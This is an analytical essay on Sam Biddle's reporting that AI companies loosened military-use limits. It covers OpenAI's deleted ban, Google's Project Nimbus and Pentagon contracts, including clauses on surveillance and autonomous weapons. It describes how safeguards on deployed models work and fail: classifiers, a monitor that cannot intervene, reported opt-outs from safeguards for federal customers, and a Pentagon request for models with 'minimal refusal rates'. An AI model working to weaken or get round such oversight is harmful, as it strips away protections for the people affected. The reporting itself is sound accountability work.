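# Sam Biddle on AI companies' safety promises and military contracts

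## Who Sam Biddle is and what the argument says

Sam Biddle is an American journalist who reports on surveillance, privacy and defense technology for The Intercept, an online news organization. Much of Biddle's recent work covers what the companies that build the most capable AI models sell to armed forces and spy agencies. These companies include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Elon Musk's xAI. They publish rules on what customers may do with their products. Biddle repeatedly argues that the companies don't hold to these rules when the customer is a government, and that the rules are therefore a poor substitute for regulation.

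Biddle's website lists earlier jobs as senior reporter at Gizmodo, a gadget site; editor of Valleywag, which covered Silicon Valley largely to mock it; and senior writer at Gawker, their sister site. The Intercept announced Biddle's hiring in June 2016, about a week after lawsuits financed by the investor Peter Thiel had pushed Gawker Media into bankruptcy. Its editors wrote that Silicon Valley had not received enough "adversarial coverage" and that Biddle would supply it. The Intercept's *About* page now lists Biddle as a senior technology reporter covering "malfeasance and misused power in technology". A reporter with that beat has little to write about when a company keeps its promises.

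The Intercept began in 2014 with money from the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and its first subject was the files that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA). It is a left-wing nonprofit that relies on donations, and its stated aim is "to change the world, not just describe it". In February 2024 it sued OpenAI, one of the companies it covers, over the use of its copyrighted articles to train ChatGPT, and the case continues. Biddle's articles on OpenAI since then disclose the suit in a parenthesis. This background is a reason to read how Biddle describes government documents with some care, though it doesn't make the documents any less genuine.

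### Where a limit on military use can sit

A company that does not want its model to help choose bombing targets can write that limit into its usage policy, negotiate it into a contract, train the model to refuse, or leave it to the law. This choice determines who can change the limit and who can find out whether anyone has broken it.

A usage policy is a company's published rulebook, which the company writes, interprets and can rewrite at any time without asking anyone. Outsiders can read the rules but cannot see whether the company enforces them. They can also miss changes to the text. When OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, the change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept found it, according to Palazzolo in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*. The wording is often vague, too. Semafor reported that Anthropic's policy restricted "domestic surveillance"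 without defining it for law enforcement, while OpenAI's prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring", which implies that authorized monitoring is acceptable. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in 2025, says in *Frontier AI labs' policies around military use of their AI tools* that the vagueness is useful because it lets leadership keep its "optionality".

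A contract term binds both sides, so neither can alter it alone. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* describes months of talks with the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) that stalled over two exceptions the company wanted: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. But if both sides agree, they can rewrite a contract quickly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded within days of announcing the company's own Pentagon deal that the rush had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said that the two sides were adding terms. Only the parties can readily check such a term, because the people it is supposed to protect have not signed the contract and usually cannot read it.

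Refusals are a model's trained habit of declining certain requests. The company controls them through training and can give one customer a more compliant version than everyone else gets. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that consumer ChatGPT, which anyone can test, declined to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, but outsiders can't run the same test on a model inside a classified network. OpenAI still relies substantially on refusals. OpenAI (2026) describes contractual red lines, meaning uses it says it will not allow, backed by technical guardrails that refuse or redirect prohibited requests and by company staff who work alongside the customer. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an essay written from inside OpenAI, argues that imperfect safeguards can still prevent mass surveillance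 because it takes a great many requests. That seems right, but it helps much less with targeting, where one bad answer may be enough, and the essay concedes that it is too soon to know whether the contract's protections suffice.

The remaining place to set a limit is the law, which Congress writes and courts can enforce, so on paper it has the most independent checkers. But the executive branch interprets the law first, and which law applies is not always obvious. Fortune (2026) explains that Title 10 of the US Code generally governs military operations and Title 50 generally governs covert intelligence work, while the Defense Intelligence Agency operates partly under each. In The Intercept's *Musk Warns of Killer AI* (2026), Biddle illustrates the difficulty with the US campaign of air strikes on boats accused of drug trafficking. The campaign has been widely condemned as illegal, but the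 administration considers it legal based on a Justice Department memo that remains secret. Several AI contracts now let the government use a model for any purpose it considers lawful, so the government's lawyers decide the limits for companies that accept this standard.

### The argument, step by step

Biddle has never laid out the argument formally. The version below is a reconstruction from articles published between January 2024 and September 2026, and some cases fit it better than others.

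1. A company publishes a limit. Google did so after its employees revolted in 2018 over Project Maven, a contract to help target Pentagon air strikes; its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the new principles "concrete standards".
2. A government customer appears and wants something that the limit rules out, or seems to.
3. The company narrows the wording, as OpenAI did with its deleted ban, or gives that customer separate terms, which is the issue in Biddle's reporting on Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel.
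4. The company cannot see how the customer uses the product, or chooses not to look. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.
5. The contract stays secret, so the public has to take the company's word that any limit survives.

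Biddle develops the point about secrecy most fully in *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a March 2026 article in The Intercept on OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Altman had published a clause under which the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance. Biddle compares that word with an answer given at a 2013 Senate hearing, where Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, and then "not wittingly". A few months later, Snowden's files showed that the agency routinely collected such data. According to Biddle, intelligence lawyers treat Americans caught up in foreign surveillance as "incidental", by which they mean secondary rather than accidental.

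The comparison is a good warning about vocabulary, but it does not establish that OpenAI's clause has the same loophole. That would require the full text of the contract, which Biddle complains of not having. His complaint does not depend on anyone's bad faith, because even a company that kept every promise could not prove that it had if the contract was secret and it could not see what the customer was doing.

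### Three claims that need separate evidence

The argument consists of three claims: AI companies weaken their limits, they do so for revenue, and voluntary policies cannot replace rules. The evidence for these claims varies considerably in quality.

The claim that limits weaken is the best supported. Biddle wrote in The Intercept in September 2026 that the Pentagon contracts show "how far the artificial intelligence industry has strayed" from its public commitments. Other outlets describe the same drift. Axios reported that OpenAI, Google and other leading companies had removed or loosened their military rules over two years. Anthropic fits the claim less well. One official complained to Semafor that its long-standing surveillance limit amounted to a moral judgment on how law enforcement does its job, and in 2026 the company refused a classified deal that lacked its two exceptions. In response,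 the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defense work. A federal judge overturned the designation in August. In The Intercept's piece on Musk, Biddle calls Anthropic's resistance "the smallest of opposition" and stresses how keen the company remains on military business. That is fair, but Anthropic kept its limits even when it lost a contract over them, so the claim should be that limits usually weaken.

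The claim about revenue rests mostly on Biddle's phrasing. He calls military work "extremely lucrative" in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) and a "virtuous revenue stream" in the Musk article two years later, but he cites no document or insider connecting that revenue to the policy changes. The closest evidence is a 2024 statement from OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix, who said that the company wanted to pursue some national security projects and that the new policy would allow "the ability to have these discussions". This links the policy change to government work, but not specifically to money.

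Revenue is a plausible motive for the companies' military work, but the articles assume it more than they demonstrate it, and the sums don't settle the question. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million per company, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI by the start of 2024. The companies may expect far larger contracts later. They may also believe the patriotic case for the work, which Axios mentions alongside the industry's desire for federal money, or fear punishment after what happened to Anthropic.

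Biddle mostly leaves the governance claim for the reader to infer. Biddle comes closest to stating it in The Intercept's March article, writing that appeals to law and contract are "only as meaningful as the people in charge want". That claim is broader than the argument needs, because it applies to laws as well as company promises. If officials can make a law meaningless, turning a company's promise into a statute will not help much unless somebody outside the executive branch can inspect what the military does with the model. Biddle's cases therefore support outside inspection more strongly than legislation alone.

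### How Biddle gets the evidence

Biddle's reporting relies on documents where possible. Biddle's own list of past work includes subjects that companies and agencies do not disclose voluntarily, such as the NSA's bitcoin surveillance and Facebook's secret censorship rules, and the website tells potential sources how to make contact over the encrypted app Signal. Procurement records are useful because they can reveal a sale that neither party announced, and local records serve the same purpose. The Intercept's *Technology* page lists a September 2026 story by Biddle based on the files of one Illinois town, which recorded more than 1,200 searches of Flock license-plate cameras in loitering cases.

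Biddle sought the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets people request government records and sue if an agency withholds them. The Intercept sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, many of which the government had heavily redacted. The request asked for final, signed contracts and expressly excluded drafts, but OpenAI and the Pentagon now say that the most striking passage, which sought models with "minimal refusal rates", came from a draft that the government had released by mistake.

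Biddle also reports it as a finding when companies decline to answer questions. Felix would not tell The Intercept whether OpenAI's new ban on harm covered all military use. Another OpenAI spokesperson responded to questions about the 2026 contract with links to Altman's earlier statements. Google's spokesperson, asked about the wording of its classified deal, talked about logistics and translation. Firms avoid discussing government contracts for many reasons, so these non-answers are weak evidence that a company has broken a promise, but they are much better evidence that the public has only the company's word to go on.

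Other outlets first reported some of the cases Biddle covers. The Information broke the story of Google's classified deal, and *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) starts from a CNN report about a faulty AI-assisted intelligence assessment. In such pieces, Biddle contributes the interpretation. The experts he quotes can also have interests of their own. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who doubted OpenAI's account of its contract, co-founded a political committee that Anthropic partly funds. The Intercept added this fact to the article on March 12, 2026.

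### What Biddle proposes, and what others propose

Biddle proposes little beyond disclosure. The March article calls the contract itself "the only proof that matters." The people Biddle quotes go further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that independent assessment of the risks these companies present would serve the public better, and called their self-reporting a conflict of interest. Vivian Dong, of the group that helped with the lawsuit, wants the public to know what constraints apply to the Pentagon's use of the technology.

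There are too few readable, dated posts by Biddle on Bluesky or X about AI firms and the military to add anything to this. The one relevant podcast is The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), recorded before a live audience in Los Angeles with Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology site 404 Media. Koebler, not Biddle, made its most political remarks, that the doomsday future is not inevitable and that the rich people driving AI "can be regulated". Biddle said that ascribing motives and agency to AI lets Altman "off the hook". He also saw a chance for a pro-privacy coalition across party lines, but because of the public backlash against Flock's license-plate cameras, not because of anything the Pentagon had bought.

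## Written limits that were dropped or replaced: OpenAI and Google

A company's published limit on military use can fail in three ways. The company can delete the limit, leave it on its website while giving one customer different terms, or keep it for everybody but have no way to check what customers do. Outsiders without access to contracts or customers' systems can usually detect only a deletion. OpenAI's case mainly involves a deletion, while Google's includes all three.

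### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Biddle asked about OpenAI's ban on military use months before the company removed it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets maps and satellite photographs for the US military and spy agencies. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an NGA official, told a conference in Virginia that he expected the agency's work to merge with "some of that ChatGPT sort of stuff" and predict things that a human analyst might not think of. OpenAI's usage policy then prohibited both "military and warfare" and "high risk government decision-making". In The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?*, published that May, Biddle called the policy "remarkably strong" by industry standards and asked how OpenAI would enforce it in the NGA's case. Altman passed the question to a spokesperson, Alex Beck, who replied with a link to the policy.

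The NGA had not bought anything, so OpenAI had no breach to act on, and companies seldom discuss hypothetical customers. But the policy committed OpenAI to very little. If OpenAI discovered a violation, it "may" ask for changes, and it might suspend the account if the violation was serious. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that the episode showed "the weakness of leaving it to companies to police themselves". Biddle had therefore published his argument about governance, in a source's words, eight months before OpenAI changed anything.

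OpenAI dropped its ban on military use on January 10, 2024. The old policy had ruled out "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new one prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI has since changed the rule again, in its *Usage policies* (2025) and *Usage policies* (2026).

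| In force | Military and national-security work | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 10, 2024 | Banned as "military and warfare" | No "weapons development" |
| From January 10, 2024 | No general ban | Users may not "develop or use weapons" |
| From October 29, 2025 | National security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" |
| From November 20, 2026 | As in 2025, plus law enforcement; OpenAI may exempt "specific partners" from certain restrictions | Same ban, but an exemption may be possible |

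The January 2024 text allowed any military work that did not amount to harming someone or to making or using a weapon. Biddle's examples in The Intercept were writing code and processing procurement orders. The new text would probably also have allowed Chudoba's plan, which the old text seemed to rule out.

OpenAI's changelog entry for that day mentions only clearer wording and "more service-specific guidance". When reporters asked, the company said it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It told The Washington Times (2024) that it was "not clear" whether the word "military" in the old policy allowed such work. OpenAI added that it still prohibited using its tools to harm people, develop weapons or conduct communications surveillance.

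Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the old policy had ruled out a whole category of use, whereas the new one emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law", and much warfare is lawful. This slightly overstated the change, because the new text still banned developing weapons even where the law allowed it. But it was a good forecast, since by 2026 several Pentagon contracts allowed roughly "any lawful use". Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies military technology, told The Intercept that replacing "military and warfare" with "weapons" left OpenAI free to support "operational infrastructures", and that it would be disingenuous to treat a weapon as separate from the command systems around it.

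The later versions are stricter than the January 2024 text in one respect: national-security customers now need OpenAI's approval. But the public can't see those decisions. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which the 2026 policy incorporates, leaves room for offensive military operations and states that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", though they require "heightened scrutiny". In 2023 anyone could read the policy and see that Chudoba's plan was probably prohibited, but whether such a plan is allowed now depends on a review inside the company.

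### Sales through Microsoft

On October 17, 2023, while the ban was still in force, Microsoft employee Nehemiah Kuhns gave a presentation at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles. One slide suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, "to create images to train battle management systems". Officers use such systems to follow a battle and coordinate artillery fire, air strikes and troop movements. The journalist Jack Poulson found the slides on a government consultancy's public website, and Biddle reported on them in The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024). Microsoft confirmed it had made the pitch but said it had not begun the work. Liz Bourgeous, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had no part in the presentation and had not discussed such uses with US defense agencies. According to Biddle, OpenAI also gave a presentation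 at the seminar, though this does not show that it knew about Microsoft's slide.

Microsoft also told The Intercept that its own usage policies would apply if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft. Microsoft had been selling GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to defense customers since June 2023. Kuhns had also said on a podcast that Microsoft let federal customers opt out of some of its safeguards on OpenAI's models, Poulson reported in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*. OpenAI told Poulson that it offered no opt-outs from its own policies and referred questions about Microsoft's policies to Microsoft.

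By Microsoft's account, OpenAI's ban did not cover one route to the Pentagon even while it was in force. This makes the deletion look less like a turning point, but it strengthens Biddle's broader case, because that route was open for at least seven months before OpenAI removed the ban.

Biddle's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (The Intercept, 2024) describes a sale made by the same route. In a document dated September 30, 2024, U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American military operations across most of Africa, explained why it wanted to buy cloud services from Microsoft without considering other vendors. It listed "OpenAI tools" among the features it considered "essential" to its mission. The purchase was worth less than $15 million. OpenAI responded that it "does not have a partnership with US Africa Command", which could be true because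 the seller was Microsoft.

Biddle describes AFRICOM as a command "whose mission is one of killing", but in the document its officials wrote about search, language processing and data analysis. The price covers a cloud package that included OpenAI's tools. The document is good evidence that OpenAI's models had reached a combatant command nine months after the policy change, but it doesn't show what anyone there did with them.

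At least one foreign military has also used OpenAI's models. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025), which drew on internal company information, reported that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the Hamas attack of October 2023. The figure combines the two companies' models, so OpenAI's share is unknown.

### Google's pledge and Project Nimbus

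Project Maven, the Pentagon contract that set off a 2018 staff revolt at Google, used AI to analyze drone footage. Google said it would not seek follow-on work. Pichai also promised that the company would not pursue AI applications with the "principal purpose or implementation" of injuring people or directly helping others to do so. The new AI principles also ruled out certain kinds of surveillance and anything whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

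The words "principal purpose" left a gap from the beginning, because companies don't rent out general cloud computing principally to injure people, even when the customer is an army. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a joint $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. Israel's Finance Ministry announced that the deal would serve the "defense establishment". Google has repeatedly told reporters that Nimbus is for ordinary ministries on its commercial cloud, and that these ministries agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy.

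In December 2024 Biddle tested that assurance in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*. The main evidence was a 63-page overview of the contract from the Israeli government's procurement website. It states that "The Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply" and that the government "may make any use of any service" in the suppliers' catalog. Biddle had also obtained an internal email from December 2020, before the bid, in which the Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that winning would mean accepting a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", which Israel could alter on its own.

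Google's spokesperson, Atle Erlingsson, replied that the company had been "very clear" about the terms and that "Nothing has changed", but would not discuss the adjusted terms. Israel's Finance Ministry called them confidential. This is the clearest case in Biddle's reporting of an exception for one customer. The documents contradict Google's statement that its general terms govern Nimbus, but nobody outside the deal knows how the adjusted terms differ from the general ones or which prohibition Google gave up.

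Biddle's next article, *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (The Intercept, May 2025), dealt with whether Google could enforce any terms at all. He described a confidential risk assessment from January 2021, about three months before Google won the contract, parts of which The New York Times had already reported. Google's staff expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software. The company could not restrict which services or information the Defense Ministry and the security agency moved to the cloud, and customers could use the services "for any reason except violation of applicable law". That is close to the "any lawful use" standard that the Pentagon obtained five years later. Google accepted these terms while its AI principles were fully in force.

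Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy that Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Biddle had reported in 2022 that Google made its full set of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the Defense Ministry. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who reviewed portions of the assessment, argued that a company that knows it can't carry out regular checks is not meeting the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights. Those principles are also voluntary, as his employer, the Asser Institute, acknowledges in *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025).

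Biddle writes that Google "knew it couldn't control" Israel's use of its cloud. The assessment's wording is a little weaker: efforts to stop harmful uses "may be constrained" by the contract. A second internal report, written after Google won the contract, supports part of Google's defense, since it indicates that Israel did agree to the acceptable use policy. But Google's staff seem to have thought the policy was mainly for keeping sexual imagery and viruses off the cloud, and they expected any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements to be resolved in Israel's favor. Google answered Biddle's detailed questions with the same statement it had sent the year before.

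### The 2025 reversal and the classified deal

Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles in February 2025. The principles still call for human oversight, testing and alignment with international law and human rights. That spring, shareholders proposed an independent audit of how the company determines whether customers' surveillance and military uses contribute to human rights harms. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, recommended voting against the proposal and cited the revised principles among its reasons that no further oversight was needed, according to The Intercept.

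By June 2026, six months after its launch, the Pentagon's Gemini-powered platform had 1.5 million daily users, according to Constantin (2026), *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. In late April, The Information had reported that Google was also letting the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Hours before that report, more than 560 Google employees had published a letter urging Pichai to refuse such a deal, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

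The contract reportedly contains a clause on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but accounts of its wording conflict. Biddle quotes it in The Intercept as beginning "We remain committed to the private and public sector consensus", and calls it "toothless and unenforceable". PYMNTS, a business news site that also relied on The Information, quotes a sentence in which the parties agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Biddle may have attributed a company comment to the contract, since his version reads like a press statement and the PYMNTS version reads like a contract.

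His verdict on the clause does not depend much on this. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and PYMNTS adds that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions about the technology's use. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says its classified deal of February 2026 leaves it "full discretion" over its safeguards. If these accounts are right, Google cannot enforce the clause, but it still has some value because it gives officials, inspectors and members of Congress a stated expectation to hold the Pentagon to.

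Google responded that it was "proud" to be one of many companies supporting national security, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). By October at least two researchers at its DeepMind laboratory had resigned. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, told the BBC that Google's oversight was insufficient for military and classified settings. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its use policies and AI principles, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. Although a review before signing can keep out a bad contract, it can't detect misuse afterwards.

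### Other explanations for the changes

Biddle claims that OpenAI and Google dropped or replaced these limits because a government customer wanted something the limits excluded. OpenAI's own account supports a mild version of this, since the company named DARPA's work as a reason for the rewrite. OpenAI would say the real problem was that the old ban was too broad to apply sensibly, and securing open-source software is indeed very different from warfare. But one sentence exempting defensive cybersecurity would have solved that problem, so the ban's breadth explains why OpenAI changed the policy but not why it removed the entire category.

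Competition with China is a better explanation for Google than for OpenAI. In its 2025 update, Google cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI mentioned no rival country in its January 2024 statements. It came closest to the argument nine months later, in a post saying that democracies should lead AI development (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's leaders may well have believed this in January, but a reason the company first gave in October is weak evidence of why it acted then. Competition with China also does little to explain why Google accepted Israel's terms in 2021.

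The war in Ukraine doesn't explain why OpenAI and Google changed their written limits when they did. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. OpenAI consolidated its usage policies a year later, and its military ban was in force that spring. Google kept its pledge for three years after the invasion. The war did change many people's minds about defense work, and it could have slowly changed opinion inside both companies. It may also be part of the "global threat environment" that OpenAI cites in its principles as the reason for its shift.

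Google dropped its pledge weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, so the changed political climate is a plausible explanation for its decision. OpenAI had changed its policy a year earlier under President Biden, whose White House later ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, so demand from Washington came from both parties. Opinion inside the companies may also have shifted, or at least become less influential. Google's staff stopped the renewal of Maven in 2018, but the 2026 letter did not stop the classified deal.

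The best evidence that money was a motive comes from Nimbus. In the 2021 assessment, Google's staff estimated that the Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, and the same document included a warning that customers might use the service in human rights violations. Google went ahead, which shows that it weighed revenue against a known risk when it accepted special terms. It doesn't show that Google did the same when it dropped its pledge four years later.

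The order of events rules out some explanations. AFRICOM's purchase cannot have caused OpenAI's deletion, which came eight months earlier. Google signed Nimbus while its pledge stood, so it did not have to drop the pledge in order to sell to a military. Otherwise, the sequence is what Biddle's argument would predict. Chudoba's remarks, Microsoft's defense sales and the seminar all came before OpenAI's rewrite, and Google signed its Pentagon AI contract in July 2025, five months after dropping the pledge. But the Pentagon's interest in AI was growing throughout these years, so a policy change on almost any date would have come shortly after some official expressed interest and shortly before some contract. Telling cause from coincidence would take evidence like du Boulay's email on Nimbus, such as drafts of the policies or emails between the people who rewrote them.

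## The Pentagon contracts of 2025 and 2026, and the national-security reply

The Pentagon deals are the best documented of Biddle's cases. The court record from Anthropic's lawsuit over its dispute with the Pentagon includes the negotiators' emails and accounts of their meetings, and The Intercept obtained contract papers. Nobody has published the internal emails behind OpenAI's and Google's policy changes. Of the companies involved in the Pentagon deals, Anthropic fits Biddle's argument least well.

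### Four contracts and a blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces. Each contract was worth up to $200 million over two years. American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and Anthropic offered them a dedicated version called Claude Gov.

The dispute started that fall, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Intercept instead reports that the breakdown came during talks about extending the 2025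 contract to classified networks, but the two accounts agree on what Anthropic refused.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. OpenAI signed its own deal for classified networks the same day.

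Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts have disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban and the order to contractors, and ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Biddle's articles on the contracts mention only this ruling. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

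The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

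### What OpenAI's clauses leave open

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon contract on February 28 and added two surveillance clauses on March 2, after widespread criticism. The basic term lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". In a March article in The Intercept, Biddle examines the qualifications in the new clauses.

The ban on domestic surveillance begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". Biddle objects that the government says this about everything it does. After Snowden's leaks, the White House spokesperson Jay Carney called the programs "legal, obviously". On this reading, the phrase rules out nothing that government lawyers have already approved. The word "intentionally" allows "incidental" collection, and Biddle cites Clapper's "not wittingly" as a precedent. The other new clause covers only "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", and the published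 text defines none of these terms. Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases.

That clause does mention commercially acquired data, which is an improvement. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, had claimed on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to analyze such data at scale. Biddle shows that she was wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. The new clause names this practice, whereas a ban that merely followed the government's view of the law would have allowed it again. The word "deliberate" may still weaken the clause, but an agency is unlikely to buy a database unintentionally.

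The weapons clause looks weaker to me than the surveillance clauses, though Biddle says less about it.

OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes Department policy, so it could narrow the ban by changing its own rules. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date for a directive on testing autonomous systems but none for the policies on human control.

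Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI either knew its red lines were fake or understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. Days later, he filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Those two possibilities leave out OpenAI's main defense, that it doesn't rely on the contract's wording alone.

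### OpenAI's defense of the deal

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out that defense. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety systems, including classifiers (programs that detect prohibited uses), which it can update. OpenAI does not install models on drones or other devices in the field, which it argues fully autonomous weapons would require. The staff it places with the Pentagon have security clearances and include safety researchers. The company says it will not supply models with the guardrails off and could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. It concludes that the deal has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic’s".

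Anthropic's evidence in court supports part of that comparison. According to the district court, Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. If OpenAI's systems work as it describes, it could catch violations that Anthropic would miss. This is a good answer to Biddle's complaint that companies can't see what their customers do, although outsiders can't verify OpenAI's description.

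Biddle doubts that OpenAI's experts could oversee an organization with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. His objection is fair if the oversight relies on people, but software can check far more requests than they can. It is less clear what OpenAI can do after finding a problem. CNBC reported that Altman told employees Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract.

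The cloud restriction also does little to limit targeting, because a model in a distant data center can still recommend whom to bomb. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in Iran, even after Hegseth's ban. OpenAI's red lines rule out directing autonomous weapons but do not clearly rule out advising a human who approves each strike.

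### What the FOIA documents show

The 400-plus pages that The Intercept reported on in September 2026 describe much closer cooperation than an ordinary software sale involves. All four 2025 contracts have a two-way "information sharing" provision. The companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform. In return, they may receive test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' AI tactics.

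OpenAI's February 27 amendment provides for company engineers to help government staff install and use its system, and they can do so in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. OpenAI presents its embedded staff as a safeguard, but the job The Intercept describes is technical support, and its account mentions no power to stop a prohibited use. That power might be in the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no equivalent section in the papers on Google and xAI, but this may mean little because it was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

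Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military technology at Cambridge, told Biddle that the documents cast "some doubt" on the companies' contractual limits. She pointed out that the companies had agreed to work on "autonomous systems" long before they publicized their red lines. That chronology is misleading for Anthropic, because the court found that its Pentagon usage policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Autonomous systems also aren't necessarily weapons. The documents are better evidence of how much the companies help the military than of any broken red line.

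### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

The most contested document is an updated OpenAI contract labeled "P00003". Its deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

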